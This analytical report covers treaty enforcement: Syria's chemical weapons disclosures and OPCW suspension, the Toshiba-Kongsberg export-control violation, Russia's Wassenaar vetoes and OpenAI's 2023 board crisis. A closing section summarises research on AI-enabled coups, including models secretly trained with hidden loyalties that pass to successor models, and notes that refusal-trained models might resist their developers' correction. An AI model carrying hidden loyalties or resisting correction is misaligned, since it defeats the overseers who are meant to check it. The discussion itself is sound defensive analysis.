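The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention left out inspections because the Soviet Union opposed them and Western governments thought germ weapons had little military value. Members later spent years drafting a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the system would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

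Biopreparat partly supports that argument, since a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. But the cover story became much harder to keep up once visitors knew from Pasechnik where to look. A right to visit military laboratories would also have been useful in the 1990s, when Russia's president had admitted the programme but his officers kept visitors out.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stronger on paper than the Biological Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections.

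| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Nobody | The OPCW |
| Where members take a suspected breach | UN Security Council | The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council and the conference of all members |
| Whether one state can block a penalty | Yes, if it is a permanent member of the Security Council | No, unless the penalty needs the Security Council |

### Syria disarms under threat of attack

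On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area of suburbs around Damascus. They killed at least 1,144 people by one count and as many as 1,466 by another, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes. To avoid them, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure from both Washington and Moscow, as Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) recounts.

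Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and inspectors confirmed that all 27 facilities had been destroyed, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had accepted this deep agreement within weeks, under the threat of bombing.

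The declaration was false. From 2014 onwards, inspectors raised 26 problems with it, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might have kept. Assad had given up most of a stockpile that the world already knew about. Hiding the rest carried little risk, because the threat of air strikes faded once the ships had sailed.

### Naming the attacker

Chemical attacks continued during the war. At first a joint team from the UN and the OPCW investigated who was responsible, but it needed the Security Council's approval, and Russia, Assad's ally, blocked its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the treaty's members voted to give the OPCW its own team for the same purpose, a decision Russia could not veto.

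This team has blamed Assad's air force for six attacks.

- **Kafr Zeita, October 2016.** A helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine, injuring 35 people whom investigators could name and affecting dozens more, according to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement by the EU's foreign service.
- **Ltamenah, March 2017.** The air force attacked three times in a week, twice with sarin and once by dropping chlorine through the roof of a hospital. The last two attacks affected at least 90 people, according to the findings quoted by al-bab (2020).
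- **Saraqib, February 2018.** The air force used chlorine on a town that the opposition held.
- **Douma, April 2018.** Two cylinders of chlorine killed 43 people, as Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack* (2023) reports.

The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. Assad's government refused to cooperate and called the Saraqib finding "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The team has also blamed Islamic State for an attack, which weakens the charge that the team existed only to accuse Assad.

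### Eighty-seven votes to fifteen

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare everything else it still had, and settle the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the conference of members suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions (DW, *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*). The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and received 85%. It was the first such suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

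Syria lost its vote, its right to stand for the Executive Council and its right to hold office, but it could still attend meetings and submit documents. Abdulghany stresses in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that it also kept every duty to declare and destroy its weapons and to admit inspectors. According to Syria Direct, the treaty does not allow members to expel a state. This limit did the other members little harm, because expulsion would have ended Assad's legal duty to admit inspectors without removing any weapons.

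### What the suspension changed

The suspension did not make Assad comply. His government never completed any of the three measures, and in 2025 the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, spoke of "eleven years of obstruction", as Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reports. The government was fighting for survival and cared very little about its vote at the OPCW, far less than about what the threat of air strikes had put at risk in 2013.

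It is harder to tell whether the suspension reduced the number of attacks. The OPCW's team has so far attributed no attack after April 2018 to Assad's forces, but the suspension cannot explain that change because the vote came three years later. American missiles had struck a Syrian air base in April 2017, and American, British and French forces struck again after the Douma attack. The fighting also slowed after 2020. The attacks may not have stopped, however. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*, the new government's envoy to the OPCW, Mohammed Katoub, dates the last documented one to 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell.

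L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the suspension of those rights as largely symbolic, though it sent a political signal. The suspension had one practical effect, which its sponsors probably did not plan: the other members had something to give back when a government that wanted international acceptance took power.

### Russia loses its seat

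OPCW members have also kept Russia off the Executive Council, but through ordinary elections. In 2023 Russia received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed, and lost its seat. It failed again in 2024, then received 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, when Poland received 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*.

The ballot is secret, so nobody can say exactly why governments turned against Russia. Possible reasons include its invasion of Ukraine, its defence of Assad and the 2018 poisoning of a former spy in England with a Soviet-designed nerve agent, an attack that Britain blamed on Russian military intelligence.

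It is easier to exclude a powerful member through an election than through a formal penalty, because nobody has to prove a violation and a government can vote against Russia without announcing it. But losing the seat does Russia little harm. It still votes in the full conference, and it can veto any heavier penalty, which would have to pass the Security Council.

### What Syria has disclosed since Assad

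Syria's new leaders inherited Assad's treaty obligations along with his weapons. Arias met the acting president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, in Damascus in February 2025, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites the next month. The OPCW says that by late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts several times. Syria had given them 34 boxes of documents in January and more than 7,500 pages in March.

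Inspectors made the most important discovery in May 2026, when they found dozens of bombs and rockets designed for chemical weapons at several sites that Assad's government had never declared. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The find proves that the old declaration was incomplete, though it does not by itself prove who fired the rockets at Ghouta in 2013. In September, Russia's UN ambassador still said he had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against Assad's government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

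In June Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified since 2014, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* cautions that the bombs were unfilled, so destroying them removed a way of delivering chemicals but not the chemicals themselves.

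The members restored Syria's rights before it had completed the required measures. Under the 2021 decision, Syria had to complete all of them first. In November 2025, the conference let the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". The conference specified in its decision, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), that this set no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 problems remained open.

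Relaxing the terms was reasonable because the original condition gave Assad nothing for partial cooperation and would have made his successors wait years to regain rights he had lost. But the members have now given up the one reward that only they could grant, and a future violator may ask for the same treatment despite the decision's language on precedent.

### A willing government that cannot find everything

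Syria now lacks the means to do much of what it leaves undone. Over 100 locations besides the 26 declared ones may have been connected to chemical weapons. At the pace of their first 14 months, inspectors would need about six more years to visit the ones they have not yet reached. Syria's foreign minister said land mines, damaged buildings and missing records are also obstacles (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*).

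Chayes and Chayes recommended help rather than penalties for this kind of problem. The OPCW has listed the equipment, expertise and training that Syria needs. By May 2026, foreign governments had paid or pledged €64.3 million for the OPCW's work there.

Other states have also made the task harder. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in the days after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. Syria's UN ambassador told the Security Council that repeated Israeli attacks had at times completely halted inspection and destruction work. Bombing may destroy weapons, but it can also bury the evidence of how many there were. The OPCW withdrew its staff in March 2026 because security in the region was worsening, and returned the next month.

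In November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that her inspectors had identified more suspected weapons equipment early that month, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA.

### Was Assad the source of the trouble?

For eleven years, inspections, deadlines and a suspension failed to secure full disclosure from Syria. Access improved within about three months of Assad's fall, which is strong evidence that the obstruction came from his government rather than from missing records or the chaos of war.

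But the Syrian army, which had used the weapons, also collapsed, and the men who took over had fought against it. In Stedman's terms, both the leader and his followers had gone. In Russia in 1992, by contrast, Yeltsin wanted to close the biological programme but left many of its officers and scientists in place, and the military laboratories never opened to outsiders. A new leader may be able to admit a violation on his own, but to end the programme he needs the cooperation of the people who ran it or the power to replace them.

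The new Syrian government also had different interests. In Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, the analyst Hawach argues that the government treats cooperation as "currency for sanctions relief" and that outside enforcement deserves little of the credit. Newsday reports that Syria regained its vote a day after Washington announced it would remove the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, which fits Hawach's argument. If Hawach is right, Syria's cooperation could weaken once it gets the relief it wants, so inspectors have good reason to work quickly.

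Nearly everything that Syria has disclosed so far incriminates the new government's enemies. The government holds 18 suspects from the old regime and has every reason to publicise their crimes. Reporting a failure that embarrassed its own officials would be better evidence of its reliability. Its one small chance to do so came in January 2026, when inspectors visited sites around Aleppo and 75 undeclared cylinders were missing from a location that Syria had reported to them. The army opened an investigation and Syria told the OPCW its preliminary findings, but in late May the OPCW was still waiting for further results.

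## Export-control groups: Toshiba's sales and Russia's veto

Export-control groups act before weapons are built, by agreeing which machines, materials and software their members will not sell freely. The groups have no inspectors, so each member relies on the others to police their own companies. Japan and Norway, members of one such group, failed to do this in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union bought machine tools for making submarine propellers. Russia is a member of that group's successor and has vetoed controls on several new technologies since 2022.

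### A group without a treaty

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, began work in Paris in January 1950. The United States and its allies used it to decide which goods to keep from communist countries. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes COCOM as a "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty, no penalties for members and a permanent staff of about a dozen. Members had to agree unanimously to restrict an item or to let a member sell a restricted item as an exception.

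Each government decided for itself whether a sale needed COCOM's approval, so the rules were easy to avoid. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, asked Washington for permission to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused, then sought an exception from COCOM because France was already supplying similar machines. COCOM turned the request down because France had never admitted its own sales, and Cyril Bath lost the order. According to Wrubel, Washington usually overlooked evasions by its allies for fear of breaking up the group.

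### Nine-axis machines with two-axis papers

A milling machine that moves along more axes at once can cut more complicated shapes, including the curved blades of a quiet propeller. COCOM's rules allowed members to sell the Soviet Union machines that controlled only two axes at a time.

A Soviet trade agency approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba Corporation. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high, for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controllers. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg used the name of a two-axis product for its nine-axis controllers. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard.

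In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines for another $10.7 million and disguised them as drilling machines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). A lawyer who investigated for Toshiba told The Christian Science Monitor that the subsidiary's top management had authorised the sales.

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian study of the affair, gives the clearest account of Kongsberg's motives. Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy, and many European engineers thought the embargo existed to protect American industry. Police found that the company had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974, though most handled only three axes. Toshiba Machine turned down a Soviet offer in the 1970s and then watched a rival in frustration, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in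 Disguise*.

Japan later banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which King's College London says cost the company over $100 million in sales. Its two Soviet contracts had brought in about $28 million. On those figures, the ban would have deterred the company if it had put the chance of being banned at 28% or more. It had little reason to think the risk was that high, because customs officers in both countries checked paperwork and could not examine the machines.

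### A letter to Paris and a year of denials

In December 1985 Hitori Kumagai, who had represented Wako Koeki in Moscow, described the sales in a letter to COCOM. The firm had dismissed him, and he had allegedly asked Toshiba to pay for his silence. He said he wanted to protect the security of Japan and the free world, according to an article listed in the Congressional Record's *Toshiba Corp* (1987).

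*The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's personal account, describes how the Japanese government denied the American allegations in 1986. Fred Iklé, who had asked 25 years earlier what should follow the detection of a violation, was by then a senior Pentagon official, and that December he took fuller evidence to Tokyo. The government rejected the evidence, relying on information from Toshiba, and began investigating only after the American press reported the story in spring 1987.

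Norway moved faster, but its trade ministry also started by reviewing the company's own paperwork. It found nothing wrong with Kongsberg's export applications because the false descriptions in them met the rules. The defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, said his government had doubts at first because earlier American warnings had turned out to be false alarms.

Neither government appears to have planned the sales. Both resembled the erratic member described at the start of this report, except that their mistakes also benefited their exporters. Japan's case is less clear, because newspapers reported that a trade ministry official had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get around COCOM's rules.

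### Sanctions after the laws had changed

Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In mid-1987 the Senate voted to ban imports from Toshiba Corporation and Kongsberg for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that allies might retaliate and cooperate less in COCOM. The Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba* reports that American companies that depended on Toshiba's parts also lobbied against the ban, and that Congress removed most of it.

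Opponents of the ban argued that Toshiba Corporation had not known about its subsidiary's sales. In August 1987 the CIA found strong but inconclusive evidence linking the parent company to transfers of microelectronics to Eastern Europe. Japan denied any wrongdoing.

The final sanctions ran for three years from 28 December 1988, according to the National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988). With some exceptions, federal agencies could not buy from the two subsidiaries involved or from either parent company. The import ban covered only the subsidiaries, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading Company, and Norway had already closed Kongsberg Trading. Most of Toshiba's American business, worth about $2.5 billion a year, could continue.

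Japan had by then raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three. It also planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway proposed higher penalties, random checks, about 50% more licensing staff and a longer time limit for prosecutions, up from two years to ten. Japan's three-year limit had protected Toshiba Machine from prosecution for selling the machines. A Tokyo court could convict the company and two executives only for supplying parts and software afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

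Both governments started these reforms in 1987, so the threat of losing American business probably influenced them more than the sanctions did. The threat came from the United States, COCOM's most powerful member, which the other members had no comparable way to discipline.

### How much harm did the sales do?

American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its earlier level. One Pentagon official estimated that catching up would cost $25 billion to $30 billion, and other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

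Wicken gives several reasons for doubt. According to Norway's defence research institute, many small improvements had been halving Soviet submarine noise every three years. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction would take about 13 years even without Toshiba's machines. Nuclear submarines were also probably easier to detect by their internal machinery than by their propellers. Experts thought Soviet workers could finish quiet propellers by hand, as American workers still largely did. The timing also counts against the largest claims, because the Soviet navy was already introducing quieter types of submarine when the first two machines were installed in late 1983.

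Many of those making the claims had something to gain. The CIA officer writes that Defense Department officials leaked intelligence about the sales to argue for more spending on submarines. Toshiba had its own reasons for its claim, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, that the Soviet Union already had French equipment.

Norway's government concluded that the machines mattered mainly because they increased output. The Soviet Union had about 300 submarines, and finishing propellers by hand was slow. This is the most convincing account of the harm, though the evidence on submarine noise is still largely secret. On this account, the Soviet navy probably already knew how to make quiet propellers, but the sales allowed it to get them sooner and in larger numbers.

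### Russia joins the group

After the Cold War, COCOM's members wanted to give Russia access to high-technology trade, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They closed COCOM in March 1994 and kept their national controls until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government decides which sales to license, so no member can veto another's exports.

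Wassenaar also requires unanimity, but there one objection keeps a new technology off the control list, and members can go on selling it without a shared control. In COCOM, one objection was enough to deny a member an exception to sell a machine already on the list. The snapback procedure for Iran worked because its drafters had made sanctions the default if the parties disagreed.

Russia has blocked controls on quantum technology, advanced computing chips, and equipment for making and testing chips, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). It has also kept out new members, including Montenegro, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

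Russia has a clear interest in voting against new entries on Wassenaar's control list. The EU bans the sale to Russia of everything on its own dual-use list, which normally follows Wassenaar's, so approving an entry would usually add to the goods covered by that ban.

Members still agree on some changes, and they updated the lists at their December 2025 meeting, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But many of the changes the EU adopted from international groups in 2026 relaxed older limits, for example on industrial lasers and batteries. One of the tighter rules, on machines that make DNA, came from the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods. The Australia Group also works by consensus, but Russia is not a member.

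### Matching controls without a vote

Governments have responded by writing the blocked controls into their own laws, with Britain, France, Spain and Canada among the first. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and certain related technology to any country. It exempted many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a commercial reason to copy the rule.

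The EU could legally change its common list only to reflect international commitments. In May 2025 its member states confirmed that they had accepted the commitments Russia was blocking, and in September the European Commission added the items to the list. This was the first time since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025).

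The EU went further in a list that took effect on 20 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The list now controls some data-centre chips with just over a quarter of the computing performance that the 2025 rule required. It also covers more equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips.

### What each way out would cost

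Wassenaar's other members can accept the veto, continue to work around it, change the voting rule or start again without Russia.

| Option | Information | Legitimacy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep consensus | Exchanges continue, but Russia sees what others share | All 42 members stand behind each rule | New technologies stay off the list |
| Go around Russia | Wassenaar's notices of refused sales do not cover the extra items | Critics can call the rules a Western policy | Members that do not copy the rules can still sell |
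| Change the voting rule | Outvoted members may share less | Outvoted members may reject the result | Outvoted members may not apply the controls |
| Found a new group | Members lose Russia's reports on its arms exports | The group has to build support again | States that do not want to take sides may stay out |

Notices of refused sales matter because a buyer turned away by one country can try another. If Germany blocks the sale of a quantum device to a suspicious company, a French licensing officer may not hear about it unless the two governments have a separate channel for sharing refusals. States with matching controls could set up such a channel without leaving Wassenaar.

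Changing the voting rule is the least practical option because the change itself needs consensus, so Russia can block it. Even under a rule of "consensus minus one", which ignores a single objector, Russia could still block decisions if one other member joined it.

Unanimity would still be hard to reach without Russia. Suppose each of the other 41 members had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal. The chance that nobody objected would be 0.99⁴¹, or about 66%, so about a third of proposals would fail. With 17 members, as COCOM had at the end, about 84% would pass. A new group would therefore have to stay small or give up the single-member veto, and so would an AI coalition that expected to update its rules often.

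In January 2024, American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or continuing without it, according to WorldECR (2024). The earlier test of harm inside and outside a coalition offers a case for doing so, since membership does little to restrain Russia's own use of these technologies. But some members might refuse to follow, and the older lists could lose support while governments negotiated new ones. COCOM's members took about two years to replace it, even though they were on good terms with Russia at the time.

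Adopting matching controls outside Wassenaar, where Russia can't veto them, is the best choice for now, because it adds controls while keeping what Wassenaar still does. The main weakness of this approach is enforcement. The American exemption depends on whether a country has equivalent rules, but Japan's rules already restricted nine-axis machines when Toshiba Machine exported them. After that violation, the United States and Japan agreed in 1987 to exchange teams of export-control experts. States with matching controls could arrange such exchanges before a violation occurs, and check some of the machines as well as the paperwork.

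## OpenAI's failed removal of its chief executive

Japanese officials missed Toshiba Machine's sales partly because they relied on the company's own account of them. The directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a similar problem in 2023, because much of what they knew about the company came through its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November they dismissed him, saying he had not been candid with them. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats.

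### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could raise money from investors but capped their profits. The directors' main duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that very advanced AI benefits everyone. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers that OpenAI used to train and run its models, but it had no seat on the board.

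Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could reverse the decision.

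### Five days in November

In autumn 2023 Sutskever told the independent directors that he did not trust Altman, and they asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Fortune (2026) reported that he confirmed this in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. In an October 2025 deposition for the same case, Sutskever said he had kept the memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear.

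On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run the company for the time being. The board said it removed him because he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien, 2023), but it gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that evening. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.

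Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. Murati supported them, so on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter demanding that it reinstate both men and then resign. The signatories said that if it refused, they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. About 500 people had signed by the time the letter became public, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually did, including Sutskever. Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

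The board gave in late on Tuesday and agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

### Who was unreliable?

At the 2026 trial, Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single event, had led to the dismissal. The directors had been worried about Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight. As examples, she had said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned the company's start-up fund. She also said he had misled other directors to try to remove her from the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival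 Anthropic. Altman said in March 2024 that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the matter with more care.

Altman's supporters thought the board was the unreliable party. Sutskever's deposition gave this view some support, even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish a paper like Toner's.

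Sutskever also admitted that his memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him. One allegation was that Altman had misreported a company lawyer's opinion about the safety review of a new model. Sutskever had not asked the lawyer and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

During the crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her view was defensible in principle, since a nonprofit created to make AI safe might have to close a company that was making it dangerous. But the board had offered no evidence of this, and the people listening were about to lose their jobs.

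After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct an outside review. According to OpenAI, the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm found the board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also found that the directors had given him no chance to answer their concerns and had not realised how badly his dismissal would destabilise the company. According to O'Brien and Hadero, Taylor said that the old board had acted in good faith and that concerns about product safety or security had not led to the dismissal.

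OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which doesn't say whether Altman had been honest. The directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back. The evidence shows that several people who worked closely with Altman had stopped believing him, but many of the allegations remain unproven.

### Why the vote did not hold

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff work for his successor. The company also depended on Microsoft's computers and investors' money. Unlike a member removed in the earlier example with powers of 3, 4 and 5, Altman kept nearly all of his power, because it came from people willing to follow him.

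Microsoft's offer also meant that Altman, once dismissed, could lead many of the same researchers without a board like OpenAI's, which could in principle stop him. By the earlier test, which compares the harm a member could do inside and outside a coalition, the directors had good reason to take him back even if everything they believed about him was true.

The staff had several reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and some stood to become rich from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who refused risked being left at an empty company. Sutskever testified that he had signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, so his signature did not show renewed trust in Altman. At least one other signatory changed their mind after learning more.

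The directors made their position worse by staying silent after the vote. Secrecy had let them vote before Altman could organise against them, but afterwards staff and investors had only a one-sentence explanation for the removal of a leader they knew. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and then campaigned for his return, so the board had not secured the support of its main source. It could have prepared a fuller explanation and a successor whom the staff would accept, though warning more people would have made a leak more likely. Nobody can know whether this would have been enough, given Microsoft's offer and the share sale.

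### What has changed at OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after objections from former employees and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, which removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, while Microsoft held about 27% and employees and other investors held the rest.

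The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. Under OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

These rules make the board's safety duties clearer than they were in 2023, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people run the company and are meant to check it. The directors can still dismiss a chief executive, but they would probably meet the same resistance as in 2023, because employees can still leave and investors now have more to lose.

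### When a leader needs fewer people

OpenAI's staff used their power to protect a leader from his board. They could have used the same power to restrain him if he had ordered something most of them thought was wrong. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check on leaders. Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey and officials who keep the government running, and some coups fail because those people refuse. AI systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons could do much of the soldiers' and officials' work without refusing.

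Suppose a leader's plan to seize power needs the help of 20 people, and each independently has a 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI systems replace all but three of them, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%.

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems built to obey one person. A company's leader could secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to follow the law. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them, including to systems the company sold to the army. A small group could also keep the most capable model to itself and run many copies of it, giving the group far more expert help than anyone trying to stop it.

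They propose several safeguards:

- Developers should train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and should apply this rule to their own executives as well as to customers.
- Outside experts should examine models for hidden loyalties.
- Companies should keep records of how insiders use the most powerful systems, and tell governments and the public what those systems can do.
- Several institutions should have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no single group can monopolise them.
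- Armed forces should buy AI from more than one developer, so that one company's hidden loyalty cannot spread through all of their systems.

These measures would require a plotter to get the consent of people with different employers and interests, much as a nuclear weapon can require several keys. They would have to be in place before AI systems do most of a company's work, because after that a chief executive who controls the systems has little reason to accept new limits from the staff.

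One objection is that a model trained to refuse illegitimate orders has to judge which orders are illegitimate, and it could wrongly refuse a lawful order in an emergency or resist its developers' attempts to correct it. Whoever writes its rules also gains some of the power that the rules are supposed to spread. Narrow rules reduce this danger. For example, a model could refuse to conceal a loyalty or disable its own records without having a general right to overrule people.

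Sceptics can also argue that a coup needs people to hold buildings, repair power lines and persuade the public, and that rivals with similar AI would fight back. These obstacles make a sudden takeover by a company less likely while several firms have comparable models. They apply less to a head of state who already commands an army and needs to replace only the people most likely to refuse.

### Leaving in protest

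Staff who distrust a company's direction can also resign. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary.

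His complaint was mainly about the race between companies. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected the pressure to cut corners to grow. He left after only four months, before receiving the shares that employees get after six. Giving them up makes it easier to believe he was sincere, though it does not make his forecast more accurate.

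Other researchers had left with similar warnings, but this time senior people who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said that the risk from current models was low, and that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling much more capable systems.

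In early October David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* he criticised the company's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

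On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio (2026) accepts that insiders have more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to release. He has a stake in this, because he invites readers to join efforts like his own nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build safer AI.

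The usual reply is that resignations leave less careful people in charge. According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, AI companies use a version of this argument to justify building dangerous systems, saying that somebody will build them anyway and that a responsible developer should do so first. Some people who worry about AI have moved in the opposite direction from Coxon. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a charitable funder, where he had studied the dangers of AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's models.

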